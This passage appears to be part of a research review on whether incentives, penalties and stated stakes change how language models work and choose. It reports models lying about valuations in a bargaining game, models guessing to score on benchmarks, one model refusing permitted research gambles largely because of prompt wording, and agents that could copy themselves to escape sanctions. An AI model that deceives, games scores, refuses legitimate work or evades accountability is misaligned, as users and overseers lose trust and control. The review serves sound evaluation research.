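Once a model had started a task, the encouraging and threatening sentences improved the results for some combinations of model and sentence but not for others. Only discouragement had a consistent effect, making responses shorter and lowering the ratings for effort and overall performance when the prompt called the task meaningless or futile. The futility prompt included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less.

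Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100. The ratings were stable when the researchers repeated the question, and they correlated moderately with performance (0.33 to 0.41). This correlation does not show that motivation improves performance, because the type of task alone explained 68% of the variation in the ratings. The models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting from one to a billion, which they could not have completed however motivated they were.

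### Instructions to try hard

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested incentives and plain instructions on the same writing tasks, because incentives could appear to have no effect if the model was already doing as well as it could. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese.

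The researchers first measured what each model preferred. They offered it many pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to its choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, so the preferences were consistent. The researchers then told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the prompts.

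The table shows how often the text from the first-named prompt won, leaving out ties. A figure of 50% means the difference between the prompts had no effect.

| Prompts compared | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to try hard, or none | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
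| Preferred outcome, or less preferred | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The models wrote better texts when the prompt stressed how much a good performance mattered. Offering them something they had consistently chosen over other things made no detectable difference. The 95% interval for that average is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is likely small.

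Part of the gain from trying hard may be due to length, because the instruction made incident reports 66 words longer on average and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But a separate language model that compared the texts on specific points found deeper arguments in the essays, more concrete recommendations in the incident reports and more fluent translations.

The last row, however, shows that a stated consequence can lower quality. The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes used in the test, so the drop may be a learned reaction to harmful requests and not a weighing of outcomes.

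### A penalty written into the payoffs

One experiment seems to contradict these results. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, had two copies of the same model divide 100 tokens (units of value in the game). Each agent had a private valuation. After three rounds of discussion, it had to state a valuation, and its share of the tokens was proportional to the stated valuation. The rules subtracted 0, 80 or 250 points from an agent's payoff if it misstated its valuation.

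Suppose both agents have a true valuation of 50 and care only about tokens. If both are honest, each gets 50 tokens. If one claims 150 instead, it gets 75, so lying gains it 25 tokens when there is no penalty and loses it 55 points overall when the penalty is 80. The researchers chose 80 because it roughly cancels the gain from lying when the two valuations are furthest apart, and 250 because no lie could gain that much.

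Zaman and colleagues counted a statement as a lie if it exceeded the true valuation by more than 10%. Across 5,400 games, all five reasoning models lied less often as the penalty rose. Their slopes ranged from −0.16 to −0.40 on a standardised scale, with more negative numbers meaning a stronger response. Llama, the only model without reasoning training, had a slope of −0.022 and lied almost as often under a heavy penalty as under none. The size of the penalty mattered about twice as much as whether the instructions allowed or forbade manipulation.

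Three features of the game help explain why a penalty worked here and not in the question-answering test. The agent was given its true valuation, so it knew whether a statement would incur the penalty, whereas a model answering a medical question has to estimate its chance of being wrong. Avoiding the penalty also took no skill, since the agent only had to state its valuation. And the penalty reduced the same payoff the agent was trying to raise, so it could work out in a few lines of arithmetic that lying was unprofitable. The promised dollars and funded causes in the other studies had no such connection to the task.

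Another game from the same study supports this last point. Six agents decided how much to pay into a common pool, and the incentive existed only in the wording and did not change the payoffs. The instructions about manipulation had about three times as much influence as the incentive.

The agents in the bargaining game still took part in every negotiation, so they avoided the penalty without giving up the task. The shell-command agents trained with a penalty for destructive commands did much the same. But stating a true number takes no more effort than stating a false one, so the game provides no evidence that an announced penalty raises effort.

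### Newer models and stated consequences

The models in Mohamadi and colleagues' test date from 2025, and more recent ones may respond differently to stated stakes. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. They raised the sure amount step by step to find when each model switched from the gamble to the safe option. A model that maximises its average winnings switches at about 10 tokens, so one that switches at a lower amount is avoiding risk.

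The researchers then told the models that more tokens would give the recipient more computing power, steer its future responses more strongly towards being helpful or, if the recipient was a person, earn them $10 per token. Eight of the nine models reacted to at least one of these consequences, and GPT-5.6 reacted to none. Of the 42 comparisons that passed the researchers' quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the safe option.

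The shifts were modest. When the consequence was money for a person, Gemini 3.8 Flash switched 0.67 tokens earlier and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 0.25 tokens earlier. Kimi K3 switched 1.82 tokens earlier when it chose for a person instead of for itself, before the researchers had attached any consequence.

Four of the newer models also became more risk-averse as the stakes grew. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff in dollar gambles from $10 to $10 million, the discount that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept for certainty grew from about 5% to about 15%. Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6's grew from zero to about 8%. In the question-answering test, by contrast, a hundredfold increase in the penalty had almost no effect.

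These gambles are easier than deciding whether to answer a question, because the prompt states the probabilities. The comparison still suggests that the earlier test was hard partly because models had to judge the chance of an error, not only weigh its consequences. A controlled test would give the same new models both problems.

Most model families have moved towards maximising the average payoff. OpenAI's full-size models switched at 7.57 tokens in the GPT-4.1 generation, 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6, which counts as exactly neutral given the steps the researchers used. Older models could usually calculate the average payoff too, but details of the scenario more often led them to choose against it. In principle, a model that always maximises the average is the easiest to steer with an announced penalty, because it treats a 10% chance of losing 10 points as a loss of 1 point. But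 it would also accept a small chance of a disaster whenever the numbers in the prompt made the gamble look worthwhile.

The study measured choices between two options rather than work on a task, so it provides no evidence about effort. All of the gambles had even odds, so the study did not test how the models would treat a rare but severe loss.

### Can liability deter an AI agent?

Legal scholars disagree about whether penalties could govern AI agents that act in the economy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that they could. The people who build and use agents often cannot foresee or watch every action, so holding only those people responsible leaves gaps. A capable agent pursues goals and adapts to obstacles, so it should refrain from a harmful act if the sanction would set back its goal more than the act would advance it, whether or not it has feelings or respects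 the law.

For this to work, the sanction has to penalize the agent that caused the harm, which is difficult when agents copy themselves, split up and disappear. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run. The company would hold the money and computing power its agents need, and a court could take some of these away.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more doubtful because traditional incentives rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Designers might be able to build in self-interest, but an agent that cares about its own money would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for. Kolt also points out that many failures are of competence, not motivation. For example, a customer-service agent that misstates a company's refund policy isn't being disloyal, and a fine wouldn't teach it the policy.

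The experiments give each side some support. In *Artificial Effort*, promising the models money did not improve their work, which is what Kolt's argument would predict. But Arbel and colleagues' argument requires only that the sanction obstruct whatever the agent is trying to achieve, even if the agent does not value money for its own sake. The bargaining game is closer to that condition, because the penalty reduced the agent's own payoff. The question-answering test fits Kolt's point about competence, since a model that cannot tell when it is wrong cannot act on a penalty for being wrong.

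Like the coding agent with capped losses, a company run by AI agents would have little reason to distinguish a harm that would bankrupt it from one ten times as large.

### Scoring released models with negative marks

Testers can deduct points for a model's errors whether or not the model responds to a penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) argues that models guess partly because most popular tests score "I don't know" the same as an error. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, illustrated the argument with two of its own small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the first three.

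| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Conditional accuracy | 24% | 46% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error loses 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error loses 3 points | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks slightly higher when only right answers count, although it made almost three times as many errors. Even a small deduction for each error would reverse the order. If each error lost even 1 point, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

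Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests instead of adding special tests for false statements. Each question would include a confidence target *t* and tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and declining earns 0. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The penalty formula is the threshold formula from training with the three-outcome reward, solved for the penalty.

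Stating the target in the prompt makes the test fair, because the right penalty depends on the use and a model cannot otherwise determine which one the tester will apply. But the test also relies on models being able to adjust to a stated target, an ability that Mohamadi and colleagues found missing in their 11 models. At first, the test would mostly show that models do not adjust to the target. It would have a larger effect later if developers began training models to score better on it, although the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on stated penalties adapted to them only weakly.

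In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its index adds one point for each right answer, subtracts one for each error and scales the total to run from −100 to 100, so a model that declines every question gets 0. Only three models in the original comparison scored above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8.

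### Do newer models know more or decline more?

A model can score better on such a test by answering more questions correctly or by declining questions it would otherwise get wrong. Nearly all of the visible difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini was that abstentions replaced errors, while the share of right answers hardly changed.

The two models may still have differed in how much they knew. The newer one left 52% of the questions unanswered and might have got some of those right. If it had been forced to answer them and got one in ten right, its overall accuracy would have been about 27%, slightly above the older model's. If it had got none right, its accuracy would have been 22%.

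Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also from November 2025, improved instead by answering more questions correctly. It got about 53% right, far more than earlier models, and took the lead on AA-Omniscience with an index of 13. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time rather than declining, much like its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was no better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. With a deduction of 3 points per error, its score would have been far below zero.

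Neither comparison shows the effect of a penalty in training, because developers do not publish full details of their training. A new model usually differs from the previous one in size, data and several stages of training. An increase in abstention could come from a penalty for wrong answers, from training examples in which the model says it does not know, or from human raters who marked down confident mistakes. In the experiments on small open models, researchers could isolate the effect of the penalty because they trained a second copy without it. Only the developer of a commercial model could make that comparison for it.

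Even the source of a refusal can be unclear. Mikaelson and colleagues also gave their gambles to Claude Opus 5.5, but it refused so often that they had to leave it out of their main analysis. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had refused none of 17,750 requests. Opus 5.5 refused every request in some of the conditions where it had to choose for itself. It refused 70% of requests in the scenarios about AI systems and 33% in those about people.

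Some of this apparently large increase in caution seems to be a reaction to the prompt's wording rather than the risk. In one scenario, about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review, the model refused 89% of requests when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the safe option first, although the choice was the same. The refusals came with a safety-filter code that gave no reason, and the researchers could not investigate further.
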